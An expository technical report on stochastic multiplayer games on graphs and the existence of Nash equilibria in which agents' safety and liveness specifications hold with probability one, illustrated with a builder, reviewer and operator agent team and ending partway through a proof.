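# Whether interacting AI agents can have a stable arrangement in which every safety specification holds with probability one

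## How a group of AI agents is modelled as a game with chance

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs that act in a shared environment, each choosing its own actions. In recent systems, a large language model usually makes the choices. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, describe an automated financial planner of this kind, in which one agent gathers market data, another calculates investment risk and a third executes the trade. The agents in such a system may have different owners and goals, and a rule that protects one owner may disadvantage another. This raises the question of whether the group has an arrangement in which every agent's safety rule holds with probability one and no agent can gain by leaving on its own. An auditor would also want the arrangement to fit into finite tables that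 a person or a program can check line by line.

Computer scientists study questions of this form with games on graphs. The subject grew out of a problem posed by the logician Alonzo Church in 1957, which was to find a method that takes a logical description of how a circuit should respond to an endless stream of inputs, and either constructs such a circuit or shows that none exists. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved it in 1969 by treating it as a game between the circuit and its environment. Most later work kept the two players and assumed that the environment tries to make the system fail. Ummels and Wojtczak (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, dropped that assumption. A system can have several components with independent goals, so they modelled it as a game with many players and with chance. This report describes their model below. *Games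 on Graphs* (2026) is a textbook on the wider field.

### The arena

A software team of three AI agents illustrates the model. A builder prepares changes to a program, a reviewer approves them or sends them back, and an operator deploys the approved changes. The builder can work carefully or quickly, and quick work sometimes causes a permanent outage.

The model represents the situation as an arena, a finite graph of vertices and arrows. A token sits on a vertex and moves along an arrow at each step. Each vertex belongs either to one agent, which picks the arrow, or to chance, in which case the arrow is drawn at random from a fixed probability distribution. The release example has seven vertices.

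| Vertex | Who moves | Where the token goes |
|---|---|---|
| s (start) | builder | "careful" leads to c, "quick" leads to q |
| c | no choice | r |
| q | chance | r with probability 0.9, outage with probability 0.1 |
| r (review) | reviewer | "approve" leads to d, "send back" leads to s |
| d (deployment) | operator | "wait" keeps the token at d, "deploy" leads to release |
| release | no choice | s |
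| outage | no choice | outage, forever |

If a vertex has only one arrow, it does not matter who owns it. Ummels and Wojtczak require the probabilities at each chance vertex to be rational numbers that sum to one. They also require every vertex to have at least one arrow, so the token never gets stuck and traces an infinite path, called a run. A finite initial piece of a run is called a history. The model can also represent processes that stop. The outage vertex, for example, has an arrow to itself, so a run that enters it stays there forever.

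An arena with no agents is a Markov chain, and an arena with one agent is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a single decision-maker facing chance. Researchers have already used language models as the agent in an MDP. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), a program describes each state to the language model in words, extracts an action from the reply, and builds only the part of the MDP that the model's choices can reach. Storm, an existing tool for verifying probabilistic systems, then checks whether that part meets a safety requirement.

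### Specifications

An agent's specification is the set of infinite runs that count as a success for that agent. Every other run counts as a failure.

The model uses infinite runs, even though someone will eventually switch the systems off, because some goals concern what keeps happening. Someone reading a finite log can confirm that an outage occurred, but not that releases will continue forever. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of formal methods for language-model agents, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) define an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and judge it on that sequence alone. This suits a single task with a clear end, but not a team that runs indefinitely.

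The simplest specifications come in three kinds. A safety specification holds if the run never leaves a given set of good vertices. The reviewer and the operator each have a safety specification that the run never visits the outage vertex. A reachability specification holds if the run visits a given set of target vertices at least once. A data agent whose only job is to deliver a single report has a specification of this kind. A Büchi specification, named after Richard Büchi, holds if the run visits the target set infinitely many times. The builder has a Büchi specification with the release vertex as its target. Releases can be an hour or a century apart, as long as they never stop.

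Parity specifications are more general. They assign every vertex a whole number, its priority, and a run succeeds if the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For example, suppose a monitoring agent must keep completing audits forever if alarms keep sounding forever. Vertices where it completes an audit get priority 0, vertices where an alarm sounds get 1, and all others get 2. If audits recur forever, the lowest recurring priority is 0 and the run succeeds. If audits eventually stop but alarms continue forever, it is 1 and the run fails. If both eventually stop, it is 2 and the run succeeds.

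We use priorities because the other kinds of specification reduce to them. A Büchi specification is a parity specification with priority 0 on the targets and 1 elsewhere. Prakash (2025) explains this for the corresponding automata in *History-Deterministic Parity Automata*. The reviewer's safety specification is a parity specification with priority 1 on the outage vertex and 0 elsewhere, because a run that enters the outage vertex stays there.

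Many real rules do not refer to single vertices, though. Dantas and colleagues mention the rule that authentication must come before data access, and Allegrini and colleagues require that the transaction agent not invest until the planning agent has calculated the risk. When the token reaches "invest", that vertex alone does not show whether the risk has been calculated. Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". An algorithm then translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the run one vertex at a time and always has exactly one next state.

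The automaton for the investment rule needs three states. It starts in "uncleared". If it reads a risk calculation there, it moves to "cleared" and stays there. If it reads an investment first, it moves to "violated" and stays there. Running the arena and the automaton side by side gives an enlarged arena. Each of its vertices pairs an old vertex with a state of the automaton, and the token and the automaton move together. In the enlarged arena, the rule about order becomes an ordinary safety specification, which requires that the token never enter a pair containing "violated".

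Liveness rules, which require that something good eventually happen, go through the same procedure. For example, Allegrini and colleagues require that every user request eventually receive a response. An automaton with the states "pending" and "nothing pending" tracks whether any request is unanswered. The rule is a Büchi specification because it holds exactly when the run passes through "nothing pending" infinitely often.

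The automaton has to be deterministic because the agents must move before they know how the run continues. In a nondeterministic automaton, the right transition may depend on what happens later, so the state would be no use as a record of the past. Adding a three-state automaton can triple the number of vertices in the arena, and adding one for each of ten agents can multiply it by 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

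This method covers omega-regular specifications, which are those that a finite automaton reading infinite runs can recognise. Chatterjee and Henzinger argue in *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games* that this class is robust for expressing the requirements engineers place on systems that run forever. Ummels and Wojtczak rely on the fact that any game with omega-regular specifications reduces, through the enlarged arena, to one in which every agent has a parity specification.

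The translation from logic to automaton is exact, but errors can enter when a specification is translated from English into logic. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues report, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. That language is not temporal logic, so the figures do not carry over directly, but in any notation a proof about the wrong formula does not guarantee the intended safety property.

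### Strategies

A strategy assigns a choice of arrow to every history that ends at one of the agent's vertices. The choice may depend on the whole history, and it may be random. Two restrictions make strategies simpler.

The first concerns randomness. A strategy is pure if it never randomises, so that the same history always leads to the same move. The second concerns memory. A strategy is stationary if it looks only at the current vertex and ignores how the token got there. A builder that tosses a coin between "careful" and "quick" each time the token is at s has a stationary strategy that is not pure. A strategy with both properties is positional, and it amounts to one fixed arrow for each vertex the agent owns. (Usage varies: Chatterjee and Henzinger apply "positional" to every strategy without memory, random or not.)

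Between a strategy with no memory and one that consults the entire history lies the finite-state strategy, which a machine with finitely many memory states can carry out. Suppose the reviewer is to approve careful changes and send quick ones back. No positional strategy does this, since the token sits at r in either case. One bit of memory is enough. Chatterjee and Henzinger split a strategy with memory into two functions, and for this reviewer they look as follows:

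- The memory update sets the bit to "quick" when the token visits q and to "careful" when it visits c, and leaves it alone at every other vertex.
- The next move, at r, is "send back" if the bit reads "quick" and "approve" if it reads "careful".

The full update table has fourteen entries (seven vertices times two memory states), and the next-move table has two. A pure finite-state strategy can always be written as a pair of tables like this, which is why it suits an auditor. Some strategies can't be, such as that of a builder that works carefully once before its first quick change, twice before its second, three times before its third and so on, because it needs a counter that grows without limit.

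### Payoffs and equilibrium

A strategy profile is a list of strategies, one for each agent. The profile and the starting vertex together determine the probability of every set of runs that an agent could have as its specification. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and a standard theorem of measure theory extends these probabilities from histories to sets of infinite runs. An agent's payoff is the probability that its specification holds.

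Suppose the builder always chooses "quick", the reviewer always approves and the operator always deploys. Each round avoids an outage with probability 0.9, so the system survives ten rounds with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35 per cent, and fifty rounds with probability about 0.5 per cent. Over an infinite run, the probability of survival is zero. The reviewer and the operator have payoff 0, and so does the builder, because releases stop after an outage. If the builder instead made one quick change and then worked carefully forever, all three agents would have payoff 0.9.

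The general fact behind this calculation is that, whatever strategies the agents use, the vertices a run visits infinitely often form an end component with probability one. An end component is a set of vertices in which the agents can keep the token forever, whatever chance does, and in which every vertex can reach every other. The release example has four: the outage vertex alone, d alone, the loop through s, c and r, and the larger loop that adds d and the release vertex. None contains q, because chance can move the token from q to the outage vertex, from which it cannot return. So under any profile, the probability of using the quick route forever and avoiding the outage is zero. The builder's specification can hold only on runs that settle in the largest loop.

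"Almost surely" means with probability one, which is slightly weaker than "in every possible run". An agent that keeps retrying a tool call that fails half the time will almost surely succeed, although an endless series of failures is still possible, with probability zero. For safety specifications, the two are equivalent. Any violation happens after finitely many steps, and every finite history that can occur under the profile has positive probability, so a safety specification that holds almost surely is not violated in any possible run.

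A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own payoff by changing only its own strategy. In symbols, write σ for the profile and (σ₋ᵢ, τ) for the same profile with agent *i*'s strategy replaced by τ. The condition is that, for every agent *i* and every strategy τ,

Pr(σ₋ᵢ, τ)(agent *i*'s specification holds) ≤ Pr(σ)(agent *i*'s specification holds).

Ummels and Wojtczak show that testing pure strategies τ is enough, since an agent that can gain by deviating can do so without randomising. The condition covers only deviations by a single agent, so a profile can be an equilibrium even if two agents could both gain by changing their strategies together.

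Each agent in the release example has two positional strategies, so there are eight positional profiles. The table gives each profile's payoffs from s, in the order builder, reviewer, operator.

| Builder | Reviewer | Operator | Payoffs | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful | approves | deploys | 1, 1, 1 | yes |
| careful | approves | waits | 0, 1, 1 | yes |
| careful | sends back | deploys | 0, 1, 1 | yes |
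| careful | sends back | waits | 0, 1, 1 | yes |
| quick | approves | deploys | 0, 0, 0 | no, the builder gains by working carefully |
| quick | approves | waits | 0, 0.9, 0.9 | yes |
| quick | sends back | deploys | 0, 0, 0 | yes |
| quick | sends back | waits | 0, 0, 0 | no, the reviewer gains by approving |

In the seventh row, every agent fails almost surely, yet none can do better by changing only its own strategy. The reviewer returns everything, so the builder gets no releases however carefully it works, and the operator never gets to move. If the reviewer starts to approve, the operator deploys, the token returns to s and the builder takes the quick route again, so the outage still happens.

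An agent's value at a vertex is the highest success probability it can secure when all the others work against it. At s the value is 0 for all three agents. The reviewer can block the builder by returning every change. A builder that always works quickly can make the reviewer fail if the operator keeps deploying, and can make the operator fail if the reviewer keeps sending changes back. The operator has value 1 only at d, where it can wait forever. The payoffs of 1 in the first row therefore depend on what the other agents do.

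### What the model assumes

Every result about this model rests on five assumptions, and agents driven by language models can strain all of them.

- The arena is finite. *Strat-Reasoner* (2026), which trains language models to play strategic games, describes the space of their possible outputs as effectively infinite. Someone has to sort those outputs into finitely many moves, much as *MINDGAMES* (2026), a competition platform for language models, separates all possible texts from those its game engines accept as moves.
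- The agents move in turns. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because a chance vertex can act as a scheduler and draw the agent that moves next. Choices that agents make at the same moment, without seeing one another's, need a different model.
- Every agent observes the whole history, including the other agents' moves and the outcomes of chance. The reviewer that returns quick changes depends on this, since it has to see whether the token came through q or c.
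- The specifications are known and do not change, so that everyone can tell which runs count as a success for whom.
- The probabilities are known and fixed. The risk at q is 0.1 on the first visit and on the thousandth, whatever has happened in between.

Under these assumptions, Ummels and Wojtczak prove that there is always a Nash equilibrium in pure finite-state strategies. As the seventh row of the table shows, the existence of an equilibrium is by itself little assurance that the agents will meet their specifications. Ummels and Wojtczak raise the same objection to an earlier algorithm for computing an equilibrium, because it may return one in which all agents fail almost surely even though the game has another in which all succeed almost surely.

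Ummels (2010), in *Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, illustrates the problem with a variant of a classic puzzle about shared resources. Philosophers sit at a round table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. Each needs two chopsticks to eat, and must think and eat again and again to survive. Before the game starts, chance removes one chopstick. If there are at least three philosophers and each grabs chopsticks as they come free and never lets go, all of them die. This is still an equilibrium, because a philosopher that puts its chopsticks down will eventually lose one for good to a neighbour. In another equilibrium, a philosopher picks up chopsticks only when both of its chopsticks are on the table and nobody else is holding any. Then everyone who still has access to two chopsticks survives with probability 1. With five philosophers, each has a 0.6 chance of survival before the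 chopstick is removed, and no protocol can raise that chance to 1 for all of them.

For this reason, Alluwaym, Main and Schewe (2026) call the bare existence question trivial in *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games*, which studies arenas without chance, and treat a constrained version as the relevant one. With chance in the arena, the question that matters for safety is whether, for a given arena, starting vertex and set of agent specifications, some Nash equilibrium has exactly the payoffs on a required list, each 0 or 1. The release example has such an equilibrium for the list 1, 1, 1, as the first row of the table proves.

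## When all the specifications can hold together

In the release example, checking eight positional profiles was enough to find one in which every agent succeeds almost surely. Larger arenas have far too many positional profiles to check one by one, and if strategies may use memory, the number of profiles is infinite. A payoff list of all ones is still the easiest case, because the equilibrium condition holds automatically when no agent can improve its payoff by deviating.

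A payoff is a probability and cannot exceed 1. An agent with payoff 1 therefore has nothing to gain from any deviation, and every profile that gives all agents payoff 1 is a Nash equilibrium. Even a group of agents that deviates together cannot raise the payoff of any member, which is more than the definition asks for. The profile also needs no threats. If the list contained a zero, the other agents might have to hold down an agent that fails and would like to deviate, but here no such agent exists. (An agent can still harm the others at no cost to itself. The operator loses nothing by waiting at d forever, although the builder then fails.)

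The remaining question is whether any profile makes every specification hold almost surely. If each specification fails with probability 0, the probability that at least one fails is at most a sum of zeros, so almost surely they all hold. The same is not true of lower thresholds, since three specifications that each hold with probability 0.9 may all hold together with probability only 0.7.

Ummels and Wojtczak therefore merge the agents into one imaginary controller that owns all their vertices. The game becomes an MDP whose single goal is the conjunction of the specifications. The controller can do exactly what the agents can do together. Every strategy profile is also a strategy for the controller, and every controller strategy splits into one strategy per agent, in which each agent makes the controller's moves at its own vertices. This split is possible because each vertex has at most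 one owner and every agent sees the whole history.

### The algorithm

Suppose every agent has a safety specification or a parity specification, which includes the Büchi kind. The algorithm has three steps.

1. Delete every vertex that violates some agent's safety specification. Then delete each chance vertex with at least one arrow to a deleted vertex, and each agent's vertex whose arrows all lead to deleted vertices. Repeat until nothing changes.
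2. Among the remaining vertices, find the end components in which every parity specification succeeds when the token keeps visiting the whole component. The vertices of these components form the target.
3. Test whether the controller can reach the target from the starting vertex with probability one.

The deletions in step 1 treat agents and chance differently because the controller can choose a safe arrow at an agent's vertex but not at a chance vertex. Several safety specifications are equivalent to a single one, which requires the run to stay inside all the good sets at once. Graf, Lin and Majumdar (2026) prove in *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* that restricting the game to the vertices from which this is possible does not change the answer for the other goals.

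For step 2, Ummels and Wojtczak start from the largest end components. A component succeeds for an agent if that agent's lowest priority in it is even. If the lowest priority is odd for some agent, any successful component inside must avoid the vertices with that priority, so the procedure deletes them and searches the rest in the same way. It makes at most as many recursive calls as there are vertices.

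Step 3 also deletes vertices, starting with every vertex from which no path through surviving vertices leads to the target. It then deletes every vertex from which the controller cannot avoid the risk of entering a deleted one. It repeats both deletions until neither removes any more vertices. The answer is yes if and only if the starting vertex survives.

In the release example, step 1 deletes the outage vertex and then q, since one of q's arrows leads to the outage. The builder's vertex s stays because "careful" is still available. The five remaining vertices, s, c, r, d and release, form one end component. Its lowest priority is 0 for all three agents, for the builder because of the release vertex, and for the reviewer and the operator because their only odd priority was on the outage vertex. The whole component is therefore the target, and the starting vertex is already in it. The token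 goes round all five vertices if the builder works carefully, the reviewer approves and the operator deploys, and this is the profile with payoffs 1, 1, 1.

A small change to the example shows why step 2 may require searching inside a component. The operator now has a third option at d, a hotfix vertex that leads on to release, and a new compliance agent succeeds if hotfixes happen only finitely often. The compliance agent's parity specification assigns priority 1 to the hotfix vertex and 2 to every other vertex. The largest end component now has six vertices and fails for the compliance agent. The procedure then deletes the hotfix vertex and finds the original five-vertex loop, which succeeds for all four agents.

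The profile in the release example is positional, but a pure profile sometimes needs memory. Suppose the operator can release to either of two customers, and each customer has an agent that requires infinitely many releases to that customer. If the operator always takes the same arrow at d, one agent's specification fails, but a single bit of memory lets the operator alternate. In any successful component, the agents can likewise steer the token to a vertex with the lowest priority for one agent, then to such a vertex for the next, and start again after the last. This needs at most one memory state per agent. Ummels and Wojtczak point out that the agents could instead choose at random among the arrows that stay in the component, which needs no memory but means the strategies are no longer pure.

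### Safety with probability one

A safety specification that holds almost surely has, as the previous section showed, no violating path. For pure finite-state profiles, any risk of a violation that is not zero also has a lower limit. Let the arena have *n* vertices, let the agents' machines have *m* combined memory states, and let *p* be the smallest non-zero probability at any chance vertex. If the profile allows a violating path at all, take the shortest one. It never repeats a pair of vertex and combined memory state, because cutting out the loop would make it shorter. So it has fewer than *nm* steps, and

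Pr(violation) = 0 or Pr(violation) ≥ *p*ⁿᵐ.

In the release example, a builder that starts with "quick" allows the path from s through q to the outage, which has probability 0.1.

A similar bound holds if step 1 deletes the starting vertex. Whatever the agents do at a deleted vertex, the token moves with probability at least *p* to a vertex that the algorithm deleted earlier, so within *n* steps it reaches a forbidden vertex with probability at least *p*ⁿ. When probability one is impossible, therefore, no profile can bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero. The lower bound may still be extremely small if *p* is small or *n* is large.

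Graf and colleagues express the same fact in terms of games. Almost-sure safety is equivalent to safety in a game without chance, in which an opponent controls the chance vertices. An auditor can therefore follow arrows without multiplying probabilities. If safety can be achieved with probability arbitrarily close to one, it can also be achieved with probability one, and this result is fairly robust. Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) prove it in *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* for a team whose members move at the same time as an opponent and each other, and who cannot coordinate their random choices. They also note that a polynomial-time algorithm decides whether such a team can guarantee safety.

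Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* that, for parity goals in an MDP too, a controller that can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to one can also succeed with probability one. But succeeding almost surely no longer means succeeding in every possible run, and an owner who insists on the latter may have to give up finite tables.

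Doyen and Guha (2026), in *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games*, discuss a small MDP with this property. It can naturally be read as an agent that answers requests either with a tool that fails half the time or by calling a human. The agent must answer infinitely many requests in every possible run, and it must almost surely call the human only finitely often. It can satisfy both requirements by trying the tool up to *k* times on the *k*-th request before calling the human. The chance of a call on that request is then 2⁻ᵏ, and these chances have a finite sum, so the agent almost surely makes only finitely many calls. In the probability-zero run where the tool always fails, the human answers every request, so the first requirement still holds.

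No finite-state strategy can do this. A machine with finitely many memory states must call the human after some bounded number *N* of consecutive failures, or else the answers stop in some possible run. Every stretch of *N* attempts then ends in a call with probability at least 2⁻ᴺ, so the agent almost surely calls infinitely often.

*Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints* (Yamauchi and Tei, 2026) gives a related example in which even the gap reappears. If an agent with finite memory must stop retrying in every possible run, it can stop after *N* attempts and succeed with probability 1 − 2⁻ᴺ. Increasing *N* brings this probability arbitrarily close to one, but it never reaches one. Neither difficulty arises if the owners require certainty only for safety specifications and accept probability one for the rest.

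### Why the size of the risk does not matter

The algorithm's answer depends only on the support, the set of transitions with non-zero probability, because it checks whether a chance vertex has an arrow to some other vertex and doesn't use the arrow's probability. Changing the 0.1 at q to 0.001 leaves every deletion and end component the same.

The answer is nevertheless correct. From any vertex that survives step 3, some path of at most *n* steps leads to the target, and the controller can follow it without any risk of entering a deleted vertex. If a random move takes the token off this path, the token lands on another surviving vertex and the controller tries again. Each attempt succeeds with probability at least *p*ⁿ, so the probability that *k* attempts in a row all fail is at most (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᵏ, which tends to zero as *k* grows for every positive *p*. A smaller *p* makes the wait longer,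 but the token still reaches the target with probability one. Chatterjee and colleagues recall that, inside an end component, the value of a parity specification is the same at every vertex, is either 0 or 1, and depends only on the support.

As an example of what this leaves out, the table gives the probability that the system runs for a given number of rounds on the quick route without an outage.

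| Quick rounds | Risk 0.1 per round | Risk 0.001 per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | below 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | below 10⁻⁴⁵⁷ | 0.00005 |
| without end | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the two columns matters a lot to a team that will make a hundred changes and then disband, but it doesn't affect whether safety holds with probability one.

A modeller does not need to know the exact risk at q, provided that it is certainly above zero. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this fact for models in which each probability is known only as a range. If all the distributions allowed by the ranges have the same support, any one of them can be chosen, which reduces the problem to one about an ordinary MDP.

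On the other hand, adding a single arrow can change the answer, even if its probability is tiny. Suppose careful work also causes an outage, with probability 10⁻¹². Step 1 then deletes c as well as q, and with them s, so the algorithm returns the answer that no profile satisfies everyone with probability one. Yet careful work would still avoid an outage for a billion rounds with probability 0.999. In practice, someone has to decide which remote failures to leave out of the arena, and the reliability of a positive answer depends on that decision.

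The argument for step 3 also depends on the probabilities staying fixed. If a tool succeeds with probability 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, every attempt has a positive chance of success, but the probability that none ever succeeds is about 0.29. Safety is less sensitive to changing probabilities, because the deletions in step 1 remain valid as long as no new arrow appears.

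### What the search costs

With parity specifications, all three steps take time polynomial in the size of the arena, for any number of agents and priorities. Much of the work is the repeated search for maximal end components. *INTERLEAVE* (Bansal and Singh, 2025) speeds up this search for programs that represent large sets of vertices symbolically instead of listing them. Its algorithm discards useless moves while still computing the strongly connected parts of the graph. On a standard set of 368 benchmarks, it solves 19 more than the closest earlier algorithm, and on the 149 that earlier algorithms can solve, it is 3.81 times as fast on average.

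A polynomial in the size of the arena can still be a large number. If ten agents have ten internal states each, the joint arena has 10¹⁰ vertices, even before adding an automaton for a specification. *Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees* (2026) avoids building the joint arena by computing a lower bound on the probability of success. Such a bound can show that the probability is at least 0.99, for example, but even a bound of 0.9999 does not show whether it is one.

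The form of the specifications matters too. Some agents' rules are most naturally written in Rabin form, which allows alternatives such as "either this vertex or that one stops recurring". Ummels and Wojtczak show that with Rabin specifications it is NP-hard to decide whether a single run satisfies every agent, even without chance. They encode a logical formula as a ring of clauses. A token moves around the ring, and at each clause it passes through one of the clause's literals, each of which is a variable or its negation. Each variable has an agent that succeeds if the variable or its negation stops recurring. A run that satisfies all these agents eventually settles on one truth value per variable, and these values make every clause true.

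Surprisingly, reachability specifications are harder than Büchi ones. It is harder to decide whether forty agents can each have their vertex visited at least once than whether each can have it visited infinitely often. With Büchi goals, the run can cycle through the vertices forever. With reachability goals, the run may visit a vertex and never return to it, and the current vertex does not show which goals have already been met. Adding that information to the arena doubles its size for each goal.

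*Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) proves that deciding whether one controller can meet several reachability goals almost surely is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case, so this growth is not just a defect of the method.

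The proof starts from a formula whose variables alternate between "there exists" and "for all". The controller sets each "there exists" variable by choosing an arrow, and a fair coin toss sets each "for all" variable. Each clause becomes a goal, which the run meets when it visits a literal that makes the clause true. The coin is tossed only finitely many times, so every sequence of results has positive probability. Meeting all the goals with probability one therefore means meeting them for every sequence of results, which is possible if and only if the formula is true.

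A second construction in the same paper concerns memory. Retold for agents, it might involve twenty documents that each need a legal and a technical check. In a first pass, chance picks one of the two checks for each document. In a second pass, a coordinator picks one check for each. Forty agents each want a different one of these forty checks done. The coordinator can satisfy them all only by picking, for each document, the check that chance did not. It therefore has to remember twenty coin tosses, which takes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, memory states, although the arena has little more than a hundred vertices. If twenty different agents make the second choices instead, one per document, each needs only one bit of memory.

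Randour and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for the special cases of goals at vertices that the token can never leave and nested goals, where each target set contains the one before it. For arbitrary goals, the running time is exponential only in the number of goals, so a few goals in a large arena are manageable. The general algorithm steers the token to a goal vertex from which the remaining goals are still achievable, and calls itself on the shorter list to determine what is achievable. The recursion is only as deep as the number of goals, so polynomial memory is enough.

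Graf and colleagues extend this recursion to games in which an adversary, such as an outside attacker, controls some of the vertices. Deciding whether the agents can win remains PSPACE-complete, even when safety specifications and requirements of the form "with positive probability" are added. If the requirements combine almost-sure and positive-probability conditions using both "and" and "or", the problem becomes NEXPTIME-hard, so it provably takes more than polynomial time. In some of these games, neither the agents nor the adversary has a winning strategy. The all-ones list uses only "and", so this case remains PSPACE-complete.

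### Agents that plan separately

The algorithm produces one joint plan with a part for each agent. If agents with different owners plan separately, they can fail even though their specifications are compatible. In the release example, an operator that considers only its own safety loses nothing by waiting at d forever.

*Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (Avni, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem on graphs with no random transitions, where a scheduler decides at each step which agent moves a token. In one example, one agent wants a coffee robot to reach the left end of a corridor, another wants it to reach the right end, and each always moves it along the shortest path to its goal. If the agents strictly alternate, the robot can shuttle between two middle positions forever. If the scheduler picks the agent at random, the robot almost surely reaches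 both ends.

Random scheduling does not help with safety. An agent that doesn't know which vertex another agent must avoid may move there whenever it can, and if it repeatedly has the chance, it almost surely will. Avni and colleagues conclude that the agents must communicate. Before each move, every agent sends the mover a list of the moves it considers safe, and the mover picks one that is on all the lists. At vertex s in the release example, the reviewer and the operator would list only "careful", so the builder would never work quickly. The method assumes that whenever each agent could still succeed on its own, all of them could still succeed together. Without this assumption, the agents may reach a vertex where no move is on every list.

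Once safety is secure, the agents need less coordination. If all the remaining specifications are Büchi and every vertex can reach every other, it is enough that each agent uses a finite-state strategy that would succeed alone and that the scheduler always gives each agent at least some fixed positive probability of moving. The strategies must have finite memory. Avni and colleagues construct an agent that steps onto its target only if it is next to the target at certain moments, which grow exponentially further apart. The agent visits the target infinitely often when alone, but under a random scheduler it misses more and more of these moments, and with positive probability its visits eventually stop.

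## When some agents must fail

Communication does not help agents whose specifications contradict each other. Suppose the builder's specification in the release example requires that an unreviewed change go live, while the reviewer's and the operator's forbid it. No run satisfies all three, so no profile has payoffs 1, 1, 1. The owners of the reviewer and the operator would accept 0, 1, 1, in which the builder fails almost surely. But an agent with payoff 0 might gain by deviating, so the equilibrium condition no longer holds automatically. The other agents must be able to respond to each of the builder's deviations in a way that keeps its payoff at 0.

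The example needs a new arena. The quick route is gone, and the builder can skip review instead.

| Vertex | Who moves | Where the token goes |
|---|---|---|
| s (start) | builder | "submit" leads to r, "skip review" leads to g |
| r (review) | reviewer | "approve" leads to d, "send back" leads to s |
| d (deployment) | operator | "wait" keeps the token at d, "deploy" leads to release |
| release | no choice | s |
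| g (gate) | operator | "block" leads to blocked, "let through" leads to live |
| blocked | no choice | blocked, forever |
| live | no choice | live, forever |

The builder succeeds if the run visits the live vertex, and the reviewer and the operator succeed if it never does. Suppose the builder always submits, the reviewer approves, and the operator deploys at d and blocks at g. The builder then gets a payoff of 0, and the reviewer and the operator each get 1. If the builder skips review instead, the operator blocks the change for good and the builder still fails, so these strategies form an equilibrium.

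The operator's choice at g matters even though the token never reaches g. If the operator's strategy let changes through at g, the run and the payoffs would be the same, but the builder could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by skipping review.

### What an agent can secure against all the others

An agent's value determines how far the others can limit its probability of success if it deviates. Ummels and Wojtczak compute this value using a coalition game for each agent, in which all the other agents are merged into one opponent that owns their vertices and succeeds exactly when the agent fails. A theorem by Donald Martin and others guarantees that the two sides' values add up to one. So if the agent can secure a success probability of no more than 0.3, the coalition can hold it to 0.3, or at least arbitrarily close to it.

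With parity specifications, both sides also have positional strategies that are optimal from every vertex. The coalition's best defence against a given agent therefore fixes one arrow at each vertex the coalition controls. Each member's part of this defence is its punishment strategy against that agent. In the skip-review example, the punishment for the builder is "block" at g, and the moves at r and d don't matter.

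For a reachability specification, a short procedure finds the vertices where the agent's value is positive. It starts with the target vertices and keeps adding three kinds of vertex until nothing changes:

- chance vertices with at least one arrow into the set
- the agent's own vertices with at least one arrow into the set
- the other agents' vertices whose arrows all lead into the set.

The agent can reach the target from any vertex in the final set with probability at least *p*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of vertices and *p* is the smallest non-zero probability in the arena. If the token starts at any other vertex, the coalition can keep it outside the set forever. So the value is either 0 or at least *p*ⁿ. In the skip-review example, the procedure starts with the live vertex and adds nothing, because the operator has another arrow at g. The builder's value is therefore 0 everywhere except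 at live.

The procedure uses only which transitions have positive probability. For parity specifications too, this information is enough to determine whether a value is positive. Once the coalition has fixed its choices, the agent faces a Markov decision process, and its chance of success is zero exactly when it cannot reach any end component in which it succeeds.

### The theorem on binary payoffs

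Ummels and Wojtczak (2009) first proved the central theorem in *Decision Problems for Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games*. Take any list that assigns each agent a payoff of 0 or 1. There is a Nash equilibrium with exactly these payoffs if and only if some strategy profile has two properties:

- It gives every agent its payoff on the list.
- With probability one, the run never visits a vertex where an agent listed with payoff 0 has positive value.

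If such an equilibrium exists, there is also one in which every agent uses a pure finite-state strategy. Letting agents randomise or remember the whole history therefore adds no new binary payoff lists.

One direction of the proof shows that every equilibrium has the second property. Suppose agent *i* has payoff 0, but with positive probability the run follows some history *h* to a vertex *v* where the agent's value is positive. The agent could keep to its old strategy unless *h* occurs, and then switch to an optimal strategy for *v*. Its payoff would be at least

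Pr(*h*) · valᵢ(*v*) > 0,

so the original profile was not an equilibrium.

In the original release example, all three agents fail almost surely if the builder works quickly, the reviewer approves and the operator deploys. However, the token reaches d with probability 0.9, and the operator has value 1 there, where it can wait forever, so it can gain by waiting. In any equilibrium where the operator has payoff 0, the token must therefore stay away from d.

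The proof of the other direction starts from a pure profile with both properties and adds punishments. The agents follow the profile until one of them makes a different move. The others then switch permanently to their punishment strategies against that agent. If nobody deviates, the run and the payoffs are unchanged.

An agent with payoff 1 has nothing to gain. An agent *i* with payoff 0 can deviate only at one of its own vertices, and its value there is 0. Every arrow from that vertex leads to another vertex where its value is 0, since otherwise the agent could take the better arrow and secure more than 0. From then on, the punishment keeps its success probability at 0. Let *h* range over the histories at which the agent first deviates, and let *v*ₕ be the last vertex of *h*. Then

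Pr(*i* succeeds) ≤ Pr(*i* succeeds without ever deviating) + Σₕ Pr(*h*) · valᵢ(*v*ₕ) = 0.

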